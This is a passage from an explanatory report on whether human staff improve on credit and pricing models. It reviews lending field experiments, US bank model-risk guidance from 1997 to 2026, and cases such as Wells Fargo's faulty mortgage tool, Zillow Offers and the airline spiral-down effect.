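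A bank's decisions on applicants with a low score but an otherwise good file can show whether its staff are able to override the score. If the bank lends to a fair number of these applicants, its staff still have some real authority. If it refuses them all, the score determines the outcome, even when an employee formally makes the decision.

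## Whether human judgment improves on the model

A firm loses little by deferring to a model if its staff would have made worse decisions. Lending offers good evidence because loans eventually turn out well or badly, and several lenders have let researchers compare people's decisions with a model's. People did worse than the model in the largest experiment and slightly better in some others. The circumstances are more informative than these averages, because the same loan officers' judgment can raise a lender's profit on one kind of loan and lower it on another.

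### Replacing the underwriter

In the largest experiment, one of the ten biggest US car lenders introduced an automated system in 2013 and began sending each loan application at random either to the system, which decided without human involvement, or to a human underwriter. The lender received about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships and made about 140,000 loans from them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

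Both percentages are relative differences. The underwriters' loans earned about $26.40 for every $100 lent, and the automated loans earned about $29.10. Roughly 235 of every 1,000 loans from underwriters defaulted, compared with 219 of the automated ones.

Jansen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the automated system was a regression equation that estimated the risk of default from facts such as credit score and income, so it was not a black box. The underwriters had a printed guideline that sorted borrowers into risk tiers, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. With the equation, the lender could charge riskier borrowers in a tier more than safer ones. The automated system's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so some of its advantage may have come from finer pricing that the guideline did not allow.

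Only about 19,000 of the loans were old enough to have reached the end of their original term. The researchers estimated the profit on unfinished loans from more than 15 years of the lender's earlier records, but the gap was almost as large among the older loans alone (2.5 points, compared with 2.7 overall). The 10.2% is also profit per dollar lent, so it does not account for any business lost because of the equation's higher prices. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, noted that the study lacked data on the applicants the lender refused. Such data would have helped to confirm that the two groups started out alike.

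The experiment is good evidence that this lender gained by replacing its underwriters. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because the underwriters worked from the guideline instead of reviewing the equation's recommendations. Someone who starts from the model's answer and occasionally changes it could still do better than the model alone.

### What people know that the model does not

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested something closer to an override. They worked with Credit2B, which advises suppliers on trade credit, where a supplier lets a customer pay for goods later. Credit2B used a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit line. Many suppliers needed Credit2B's report to get a credit line approved internally, so their staff had limited room to depart from it.

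At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider to move the recommended credit line up or down. Credit2B told them to use it when they had information about a customer that the model did not have. The other suppliers saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommendations by 18% more than those without it. They shifted credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the other group's, and the chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell by more.

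The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts. With public companies, and with private firms on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, suppliers who had the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues infer that the model was already using what such firms put online. People could still add information from dealing with the customer. One comment in the suppliers' files records a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

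Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment also compared more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with the model's. Across the sample, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, so the group without the slider was not strictly following the model.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese lender that went further and reversed full automation. The company, in Zhejiang province, lends to small business owners. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made all of them from 2021 to the middle of 2023. The company then brought people back because of regulation and competition, not because anyone had shown that they were better. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer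 make up for high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of customers, whose prospects were harder to judge from data alone.

The AI still assesses every application, using more than 20,000 variables, and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had advised refusing 61% of them. Because the sample includes only approved loans, this is not the overall override rate. The company may not keep records of applicants it turned away, including those for whom the AI recommended refusal and the officer agreed.

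For each loan, the researchers calculated how much more or less the company earned than it would have earned by following the AI, as a percentage of the amount lent. Officers added 0.2% on average, but their contribution varied with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted that family would support the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 points |
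| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| A client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |
| Officer decided around a national holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |

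The first three rows fit the trade credit result. An officer might learn in the meeting that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished, or that a son was willing to help with repayments. On a loan of 160,000 yuan, the 0.46 points for family support would be worth about 740 yuan. These are correlations, and each factor accounts for very little of the variation between loans.

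### What people are paid to do

When employees know more than the model, the firm benefits only if they use that knowledge in its interest. The car lender's underwriters had some reason not to. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They also bid against other lenders for each loan, so offering a low interest rate improved their chances of getting the contract.

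The lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, or $25,000 on a $20,000 car. An underwriter who got the loan down from $25,100 to $24,900 could offer a competitive rate, although the borrower was hardly any safer. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters' loans clustered just below the limit. Among loans in that range, automated loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than underwriters' loans after three years, and they were more profitable by 7.5 points instead of the usual 2.7.

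The Chinese lender had a similar problem. It judged its loan department largely by the number of loans approved, and a large screen in the meeting room showed each officer's progress in real time. Officers contributed 0.7 points less per loan when they had fallen behind, which was the case for 41% of loans. If the pressure was the cause, it lowered the average across all loans by about 0.3 points, more than the officers' average gain.

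In July 2024 the company began to give default rates the same weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. The penalty for hometown ties shrank from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the benefit from information about family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79. But the penalty for being behind colleagues grew from 0.60 to 0.94, and the penalty for deciding in the busiest hours rose from zero to 0.60. Officers with more to lose from a bad loan may have worked harder on each application and become more tired. The company also separated loan approval from loan sales at around the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

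An override that looks bad can still be good for business. Suppliers with the slider took on more credit risk with customers that several suppliers were competing for, and those customers paid less reliably. Yet these suppliers' total orders rose by 68% more than those of the other group. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, but suppliers also want sales. The order data did not identify individual customers, so it is unclear whether the extra orders came from those who had received more credit.

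### Hard cases and tired officers

*Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the equation did about equally well on simple, low-risk car loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse while the equation's stayed fairly stable. Jansen and colleagues counted a loan as complex if models trained on earlier loans tended to make large errors in predicting defaults on loans like it.

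This seems to contradict the trade credit experiment, in which people helped most with the customers the model had the least data on. The outcome was hard to predict in both cases, but the suppliers dealt with their customers directly and could know things that were missing from the data. The car lender's underwriters mostly weighed the same facts that went into the equation, and a person with nothing to add to those facts is likely to combine them less well than a regression does.

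The Chinese results fit that explanation. Officers did worst, by 1.47 points, with borrowers who had loans from other lenders. Working out whether someone with several debts can repay is mostly calculation, and the AI had the figures. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust software even when it does better. One officer told them, "we have better judgement than the model". But the researchers did not measure aversion directly, and officers who trusted the AI could also have struggled with complicated debts.

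Fatigue is easier to separate from difficulty, because the company assigned applications to officers at random. The officers' contribution was 0.23 points lower from 10 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 5 p.m., when they approved the most loans. The effect is small, but it is a reason not to judge people's ability by decisions they made in a rush.

Officers also need to know which recommendations to question. Tian Lu of Arizona State University studied this in a field experiment, "The Power of Disagreement", which he describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Only some of the loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the reasons made their disagreements with the algorithm more accurate, but not much more frequent. Evaluators who saw them were better at noticing when the reasons did not fit together, which was when an override was most likely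 to help.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. An evaluator who overrides it 40 times, correcting 30 mistakes and adding 10, finishes with 30. A more suspicious evaluator who overrides it 200 times might correct 45 mistakes but would add 155, finishing with 160. Lu found that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

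According to Lu, the main benefit was that the lender refused fewer people who would have repaid, without a significant rise in bad loans. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the lender gained. Approving a good applicant may matter a great deal to that person but earn the lender very little. If a good loan earns $100 and a default costs $4,000, as in the earlier example, an officer who approves applicants the model would refuse has to be right 40 times out of 41 to break even.

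Lu and Yingjie Zhang of Peking University have also run experiments with a Chinese microlending platform, using default rates to judge when people and AI work best together. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Better together* (2025), Lu says that people are good at unusual situations and AI is good at handling large amounts of information. This summarizes the other studies reasonably well too, if "unusual" means that the person has learned something new, not just that the file is complicated.

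### Why an average near zero can mislead

The Chinese officers' average contribution of 0.2% is weak evidence that the company could do without them, because the estimate depends on what the company would have earned by following the AI, which nobody can observe. For the loans the AI wanted to refuse, the researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

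The calculation also assumes that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. This matters because officers approved much larger loans, averaging about 162,000 yuan against the AI's 127,000, and charged lower interest. The company earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan and would have earned 12,109 by following the AI. For every 100 yuan of approved credit, that is about 8.1 yuan for the officers and 9.5 for the AI. The officers earned more per loan by lending more at a lower margin, which is a good policy only if the company has money to spare and larger loans are no riskier. The study cannot properly test whether larger loans are riskier, because the company almost always recovers its principal eventually.

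Even an accurate average would hide how much the effect of officers' judgment varies from loan to loan. Chen and colleagues report that officers added value on 57% of loans and reduced it on the rest. If the gains averaged 3.5% and the losses 4.2%, the overall average would be a gain of about 0.2%. Keeping only the good decisions would raise it to 2%. Nobody can identify the good decisions perfectly in advance, and some of the gains and losses are luck. But a company can act on some of the differences in the table, for example by not letting officers handle applicants from their own hometown.

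The analysts who adjust airlines' demand forecasts face a similar gamble. In the earlier example, the software forecasts an average of 60 full-fare passengers and protects 66 seats. Suppose a trade fair will raise the true average to 80. Without an adjustment, the airline protects 20 seats too few and loses about $1,500 on the flight. An analyst who knows about the fair can prevent that loss by adding 20 to the forecast, but if the fair attracts nobody, the same adjustment costs about $1,200. An analyst who is right four times out of nine breaks even, because four gains of $1,500 equal five losses of $1,200. The airline would see an average gain of zero, although the four correct adjustments were worth $6,000.

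Averages can also hide value that human judgment adds only when conditions change. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared automated and human decisions on US car loans before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies were more likely to automate a decision once the borrower's credit score passed certain thresholds, such as 720 at Nissan. Khoei used about 180,000 loans near these thresholds. Borrowers just above and just below a threshold are otherwise similar, so the comparison comes close to a randomized experiment.

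Before the pandemic, default rates did not differ significantly between automated loans and those approved by underwriters. Among loans made after it began, the automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years. Khoei attributes this to the models being trained on data from calmer years, while underwriters could respond to the news. The underwriters approved smaller loans for shorter terms, and Khoei thinks they also anticipated layoffs and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated.

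The 14.3-point estimate is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold changed the chance that a loan was automated by less than 10 points on average, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, more than tenfold. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, which may have caused some of the defaults. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, since Khoei also found that lenders that automated everything did worse during the pandemic than those that kept some underwriters.

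If that is right, a lender could easily dismiss its underwriters for sensible reasons and regret it later. Suppose human review costs $20 a loan and saves nothing for nine years, then saves $300 a loan in the tenth. A manager who looked at any of the first nine years would see only the cost, but over all ten, with the same number of loans each year, review saves $300 for every $200 it costs.

Underwriters are also hard to replace at short notice. Lenders that used both methods sent only modestly more loans to people during the pandemic, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring was slow. The Chinese company rebuilt its staff after two and a half years of full automation by hiring new officers with experience at other financial institutions. It could do this partly because other lenders had kept employing people to assess loans.

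## How checks on the models weakened

Four checks can catch a bad model. In case-by-case review, a person looks at a credit decision or a price before it takes effect. A firm that drops this review can still use the other three. Override records show where staff departed from the software and how those decisions turned out. In independent validation, people who did not build the model test whether it works as intended. Under outside supervision, a regulator can examine a model and press for changes.

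Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. A loan officer may learn that an applicant missed payments because of an illness, but will not notice that the model rejects slightly too many people. A validator with a year of results can detect the excess rejections but will never hear about the illness.

Case-by-case review has clearly weakened, usually because firms deliberately reduced it. Upstart has automated most of its loans, and the hotel managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied left most prices alone. The evidence is more mixed for override records, validation and supervision. Lenders have long recorded overrides, and nothing public shows that they have stopped. Many property managers, however, allegedly had to explain their overrides to RealPage, the company selling the recommendations. In US banking, validation and supervision grew stronger for decades after lenders adopted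 scores, and regulators loosened their guidance on both only recently. Airlines, hotels and landlords had less outside checking to lose, because no comparable regulator tested whether their pricing models worked.

### What the OCC asked for in 1997

In May 1997 the OCC wrote to every national bank about credit scoring. Its examiners had found that some banks had staff who could not monitor their models, others kept records too poor for testing, and others used scores on products or regions the developers had not built them for. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told managers that they "must" understand their models thoroughly, validate them regularly and review how overrides performed.

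The OCC sorted overrides into three kinds by reason. Policy overrides follow a special rule set by management. Informational overrides rest on a fact the model lacks, such as a large deposit at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on "gut feeling". A bank that tracked each kind separately could find out whether its officers' information predicted repayment better than their hunches did.

The bulletin also defined override rates, measuring low-side overrides as a share of all applicants below the cut-off and high-side overrides as a share of all those above it. Some banks sent everyone scoring between 190 and 210 to an analyst and then left those applicants out of the calculation. The OCC thought this was wrong and wanted the banks to use 210 as the cut-off.

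Leaving out the band can make a bank's low-side rate much lower. Suppose 300 applicants score below 190 and the bank approves 6 of them, while another 100 score in the band and it approves 60. The rate is 2% without the band, but 16.5% (66 of 400) by the OCC's method, which includes it.

Validation is slow because loans take time to go bad. The OCC wrote that a borrower's quality normally takes 18 to 24 months to become apparent, and that a replacement model may take another 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. A bank that waited for defaults could therefore need two and a half to four years to respond to a change in its market. To detect changes earlier, the OCC wanted banks to compare new applicants with the people in the sample used to build the model, every quarter or even every month at large lenders.

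A bank's losses can also exceed its forecast even when its model is accurate for every group of borrowers. Suppose a bank mails card offers to two groups, and its model correctly predicts default rates of 2% for one and 6% for the other. The bank expects equal numbers from each group to accept, so it forecasts a 4% default rate overall. If three-quarters of those who accept come from the 6% group, the overall rate is 5%. The OCC had seen this happen often enough to start researching it.

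The bulletin strengthened validation and made overriding harder. The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum override rate and to phase out overrides that nobody had shown to be effective. It warned that too many overrides defeat the purpose of scoring. According to an undated answer on BankersOnline, a trade website, the "word on the street" was that OCC examiners looked more closely at lenders that overrode more than 10% of scores, though no written procedure contained that figure. A bank also had to show that its overrides worked, which gave cautious managers another reason to discourage them.

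### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued much broader guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered all kinds of quantitative models, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, the agencies were responding to the 2008 financial crisis, which came after banks had relied on models that understated how badly things could go wrong at the same time.

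The guidance centered on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The agencies held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An analyst who understands the model but whose bonus depends on its launch has little incentive to find fault. An outside auditor who does not know statistics lacks competence, and a skilled, independent validator lacks influence if nobody has to act on the validator's reports.

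SR 11-7 also gave more weight to overrides as evidence about the model. The agencies treated a high override rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding, as well as a mark against the staff. They drew the same conclusion about the model if overrides consistently improved on it.

### The change of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, and the documents themselves show how the guidance changed:

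| | 1997 | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Credit scores | Quantitative models of all kinds | Complex statistical, economic and financial models, except generative and agentic AI |
| Main audience | All national banks | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with over $30 billion |
| Overrides | Record by reason, limit the rate, follow the results | Analyze reasons and results | Not mentioned |
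| Validation | Regular, with independent review as a help | Independent of developers, with detail on reporting lines and pay | Quality of the review matters more than reporting lines |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still describes effective challenge as the work of experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to bring about change. But the agencies now mostly describe what "sound practice involves", whereas in 1997 the OCC told bank managers what they "must" do.

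They also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it sounds. Under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticize a bank merely for departing from guidance, and a footnote to the new text keeps the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner who finds an untested credit model must now argue that it endangers the bank or breaks the law, which is harder than pointing to a missing validation report.

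The guidance's AI exclusion covers only generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. A chatbot-style assistant that sorts loan applications for an officer is therefore excluded. The guidance still applies to other machine learning, such as a large bank's credit model built from thousands of decision trees.

Regulation B also remains in force, including its conditions for scoring systems and its requirement that lenders give reasons. But it is a weak substitute for the old guidance on testing, because a lender whose score fails those conditions can keep lending and loses little more than the right to score applicants by age.

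### Reasons and replies

The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling, and said they wanted oversight to fit each bank's size and risk. Orrick adds that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, particularly at small banks. That complaint is reasonable, since a community bank that buys one scorecard from a vendor has little use for the validation department of a global bank. On generative and agentic AI, the agencies' reason was that the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving".

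Large parts of the industry had not asked for the guidance to exclude AI. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association told the White House science office that the principles of model risk management should apply to banks' use of AI, and asked regulators to clarify how (CBA 2025). The American Bankers Association welcomed the new text, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

The American Banker column accepts that rules written for statistical models fit language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Its main concern is agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's input. If each of five agents in a chain is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time, which validating each agent separately would not reveal.

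Others thought banks and examiners already had enough to work with. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to face the risks even if technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) points to tools examiners can use now. State attorneys general were less satisfied. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

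In April the agencies said they would publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners reviewing "Super Intelligence", the current administration's name for AI. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers some of what was left out in April. The OCC suggests judging a system by the harm it could do and the authority it has rather than by its sophistication, so a simple program that can move money may need more control than an advanced one that drafts memos.

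The OCC's framework separates human-in-the-loop control, where a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from human-on-the-loop control, where a person monitors the system and can step in. Human-on-the-loop control resembles auto-accept or full automation. The OCC says the monitor needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority, a condition many of the hotel managers would have failed. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards, or even expectations, for banks.

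Other supervisors have also become more active. In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for state examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that banking regulators were stepping up work on AI risks in October. However, recent federal policies make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks, and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop those policies (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

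Examiners are therefore asking more questions about AI but have less written guidance to hold banks to. It is too early to know whether banks test their models less as a result, and no public figures show that validation has declined. Orrick suggests that banks review policies such as fixed validation cycles and structural independence, so some will probably loosen them.

The credit union regulator has no authority to examine technology vendors, including those that build the models credit unions buy. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, has recommended since 2015 that Congress consider granting that authority.

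### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

Stricter guidance did not always work. Throughout SR 11-7's first seven years, Wells Fargo used a faulty tool to decide which struggling homeowners should get easier mortgage terms. The bank disclosed in a quarterly filing in August 2018 that the tool had miscalculated attorneys' fees for some customers in foreclosure. As a result, the bank had wrongly denied about 625 of them a loan modification, or failed to offer one, and about 400 of those cases ended in a completed foreclosure.

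In November 2018, after a wider review, Wells Fargo raised both figures, to about 870 customers wrongly denied or not offered help and about 545 foreclosures. The affected accounts had been in foreclosure at some point between March 2010 and April 2018. Some of the 545 families might have lost their homes even with a modification, since some borrowers default again.

Overstated fees can change the decision when modifying a loan is only slightly better for the lender than foreclosing. Suppose a modification would leave the lender $2,000 better off, but the tool adds $3,000 in fees that the borrower does not owe. The modification now appears $1,000 worse than foreclosure, so the tool rejects it. An employee reading the file would see an ordinary refusal supported by a number, and would have to recalculate the fees to find the mistake.

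Aggregate monitoring would also have struggled to catch the error. The 870 customers work out to about nine a month at one of the country's largest mortgage companies, too few to move an overall approval rate noticeably. The better check was to run cases with known answers through the software and confirm that it calculated them correctly. SR 11-7 discussed verifying computer code in this way, but Orrick lists that discussion among the material missing from the 2026 guidance. The new guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model, so a bank might reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover a fee calculation at all.

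Having a validation function did not guarantee that anyone with influence would act on its findings. Wells Fargo corrected the first error in October 2015 but did not tell the public for almost three years. In a December 2022 consent order covering a wider set of problems, the CFPB found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of modifications and had known about the problem for years before addressing it.

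### Zillow Offers

Zillow, the US property website, is an example from outside both industries. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a program that bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. Zillow based each offer on a software forecast of what the home would sell for several months later.

On November 2, 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying program and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. It wrote down the value of the homes it held by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each of the 9,790 homes it held at the end of September. Chief executive Rich Barton blamed home prices, which he said had been far harder to forecast than the company expected.

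The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Zillow managers, wanting to buy more homes, had raised offers above what the algorithm produced and limited pricing staff's ability to change them. Shareholders who sued Zillow made similar allegations. The claim is plausible, but it rests on unnamed employees and one side in a lawsuit. If it is true, the program is a poor example of a firm blindly following its model, because managers were raising the model's offers and limiting their own experts' ability to lower them.

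Those experts mattered because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so the model is right on average. If 60% of owners accept the high offers and 20% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the homes Zillow buys are overpriced, and it overpays by an average of $10,000. The same kind of selection skewed the card offers in the OCC's 1997 example. An expert who knows that a house backs onto a noisy road can withdraw an offer that is too high before the owner accepts it.

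Market swings also played a part. Opendoor, a larger rival with a similar business, kept buying homes, which suggests that Zillow's own choices made things worse. But Opendoor then lost about $1.4 billion in 2022.

A firm's own losses can serve as a fifth check, but only on errors that lose it money. Zillow's mistake showed up within months because the company owned the houses. Wells Fargo's lasted for eight years, and most of the losses fell on borrowers who did not know the bank had made a mistake.

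### The EU timetable for credit scoring

The European Union is adding checks through its AI Act, which classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The main duties for high-risk credit systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators have agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

The duties correspond fairly closely to the four checks. Providers must test their systems, document them and design them so that a person can disregard or reverse an output. Lenders must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, who should know that people tend to trust automated results too much. National authorities supervise both providers and lenders.

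The Act is weakest on independent validation. It lets providers assess their own credit-scoring systems for compliance. It also generally exempts systems in use before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly, so the postponement gives lenders 16 more months to introduce models that could escape most of these duties.

### Whether staff lost their skills

There is little evidence from lending and pricing for a fifth kind of decline that people often add to this history, in which staff who rely on software forget how to do the work themselves. The worry is reasonable, since an underwriter who sees only the hardest cases gets little practice at ordinary ones.

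Most of the evidence that staff lost skill fits other explanations equally well. The 1997 bulletin described staff who were inadequately trained to monitor models, but they may never have had that skill. The Chinese lender that returned to human decisions hired experienced officers from elsewhere because it had eliminated the job, not because its old officers had become worse at it. Zillow's pricing experts were allegedly no longer allowed to act on what they knew. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, analysts still adjust forecasts, so they get regular practice at that but hardly any at setting seat limits by hand.

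A lender could measure how much skill its officers have lost by giving them a sample of old applications every year, without the model's recommendations, and comparing their predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. None of the lending studies described so far reports such a test.

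## Models that learn from the results of their own decisions

A validator normally tests a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. This test can fail when the model's own decisions helped produce the results. An airline observes demand only at the fares it offered, and a lender observes repayment only among the applicants it accepted. If the model is wrong, the missing results may be the ones that would have exposed the mistake.

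### The spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes how an airline's revenue can fall further each time it updates its forecasts. This happens because the airline forecasts full-fare demand from past full-fare sales, ignoring that some people who would pay full fare will buy a discount ticket if they can.

Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 80 customers. All of them would pay $200, but they take a $100 fare if one is on sale, and the discount seats sell first. Because the discount fare is half the full fare, an airline using Littlewood's rule protects as many seats as it expects to sell at full fare. With a forecast of 60, it protects 60 seats and sells 40 at a discount. The other 40 customers pay full fare, and the airline uses 40 as its next forecast.

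| Flight | Forecast and seats protected | Discount sales | Full-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 | $12,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 0 | $8,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 | $8,000 |

Selling only at full fare would have brought in $16,000 every time.

After the first flight, each forecast matches the latest recorded sales exactly, and nothing in the records indicates that it is too low. On each of the first three flights, 20 protected seats stay empty, so the airline seems to have protected too many. It never turns away anyone who asks for a full-fare seat, so it has no unmet demand to add to its recorded sales. On the fourth flight, it forecasts zero full-fare sales and makes none. If the airline put that flight's sales into a revenue opportunity model like the one American used, it would conclude that it had earned all of the $8,000 available.

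Even an airline that starts with the correct forecast, 80 people willing to pay full fare, begins the same decline. It protects 80 seats and sells the other 20 at a discount to people who would have paid full fare, so it records 60 full-fare sales. Averaging over many flights only slows the decline. If the airline moves its forecast 5% of the way towards the latest sales each time, it protects one seat fewer on each flight than on the last and loses another $100, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a weak market.

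The example is extreme because every customer is flexible. In a conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a market in which a third of the customers wanted only discount tickets, a third wanted only full-fare tickets, and a third would take whichever was cheaper. The discount fare was 70% of the full fare, and the airline's model left out the flexible group.

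The best policy was to protect 95 of the 100 seats, but the airline's model gave a protection level of 70. With a full fare of $100, that mistake costs about 6% of revenue, leaving roughly $9,100 a flight instead of $9,650. When the airline kept updating its protection level from its own sales, the level fell to the worst possible value, where a flight earns about $7,100, or 26% less than under the best policy.

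More complete data would not necessarily have prevented this. Kleywegt and colleagues point out that the spiral can occur even if the airline counts everyone who asks for a full fare after the plane is full, because that number still depends on how long the discount was on sale. Their evidence is mathematical. They mention that some practitioners already knew of the effect, but they do not show how much any airline lost.

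### How an airline can stop the spiral

Littlewood's rule is safe when the two groups of customers do not overlap. American's advance-purchase and Saturday-night conditions kept business travellers out of the cheap seats, so full-fare sales remained a fairly good measure of full-fare demand. When an airline drops such conditions to match a low-cost rival, business travellers can buy the cheap seats, and full-fare sales no longer measure full-fare demand as well.

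Without those conditions, the airline has to forecast how customers choose between fares, not just how many tickets it will sell at each. One method airlines developed for this, hybrid forecasting, separates the customers whom ticket conditions keep in a particular fare class from those who will buy whatever is cheapest. For the second group, the airline forecasts the total number of customers and estimates what share would still buy at each higher fare. More general choice models, such as the one in *Network Revenue Management Under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, estimate the probability that a customer picks each option on sale.

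The airline can then count the full-fare revenue it might lose as a cost of selling a discount ticket. On a flight with seats to spare, a $100 sale adds no revenue on average if the buyer had a 50% chance of paying $200. In the example, everyone would have paid $200, so each discount sale costs the airline $100 and it should not offer the discount. Airlines publish little about their forecasting, so it is hard to tell how widely they use these methods or how well the methods work.

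These methods also depend on knowing how many people would pay more. An airline at the bottom of the spiral has no recent data on this, because it always has the discount fare on sale. To find out, it has to close the discount on some flights and see how many customers still buy. In the example, revenue on the first such flight would double to $16,000. But if only 20 of the 80 customers were willing to pay $200, the flight would earn $4,000 instead of $8,000. Running the test on one flight in 20 would then cost an average of $200 a flight, or 2.5% of revenue.

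An analyst who remembered when the flight sold well at full fare might unintentionally run the same test by raising the forecast manually. The next flight would then have full-fare sales that the software had stopped predicting.

### The loans a lender never makes

An airline sees what its customers buy, but a lender gets no repayment record for an applicant it refuses. In the formal model in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker publishes a predictive model, people respond to it, and the decision-maker scores them but sees the outcome only for those above the cut-off.

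Wrong refusals are therefore much harder to detect than wrong approvals. On the scale used earlier, suppose a scorecard gives self-employed applicants 620 points when they deserve 580. For every 1,000 loans, the lender expects 16 defaults but gets about 63 and loses $156,000, so it soon corrects the score. Now suppose they deserve 620 and the scorecard gives them 580. The lender refuses them all and gives up $33,000 in profit per 1,000 applicants. It has no record of this loss, and the next scorecard will repeat the mistake because the lender builds it from data on accepted applicants.

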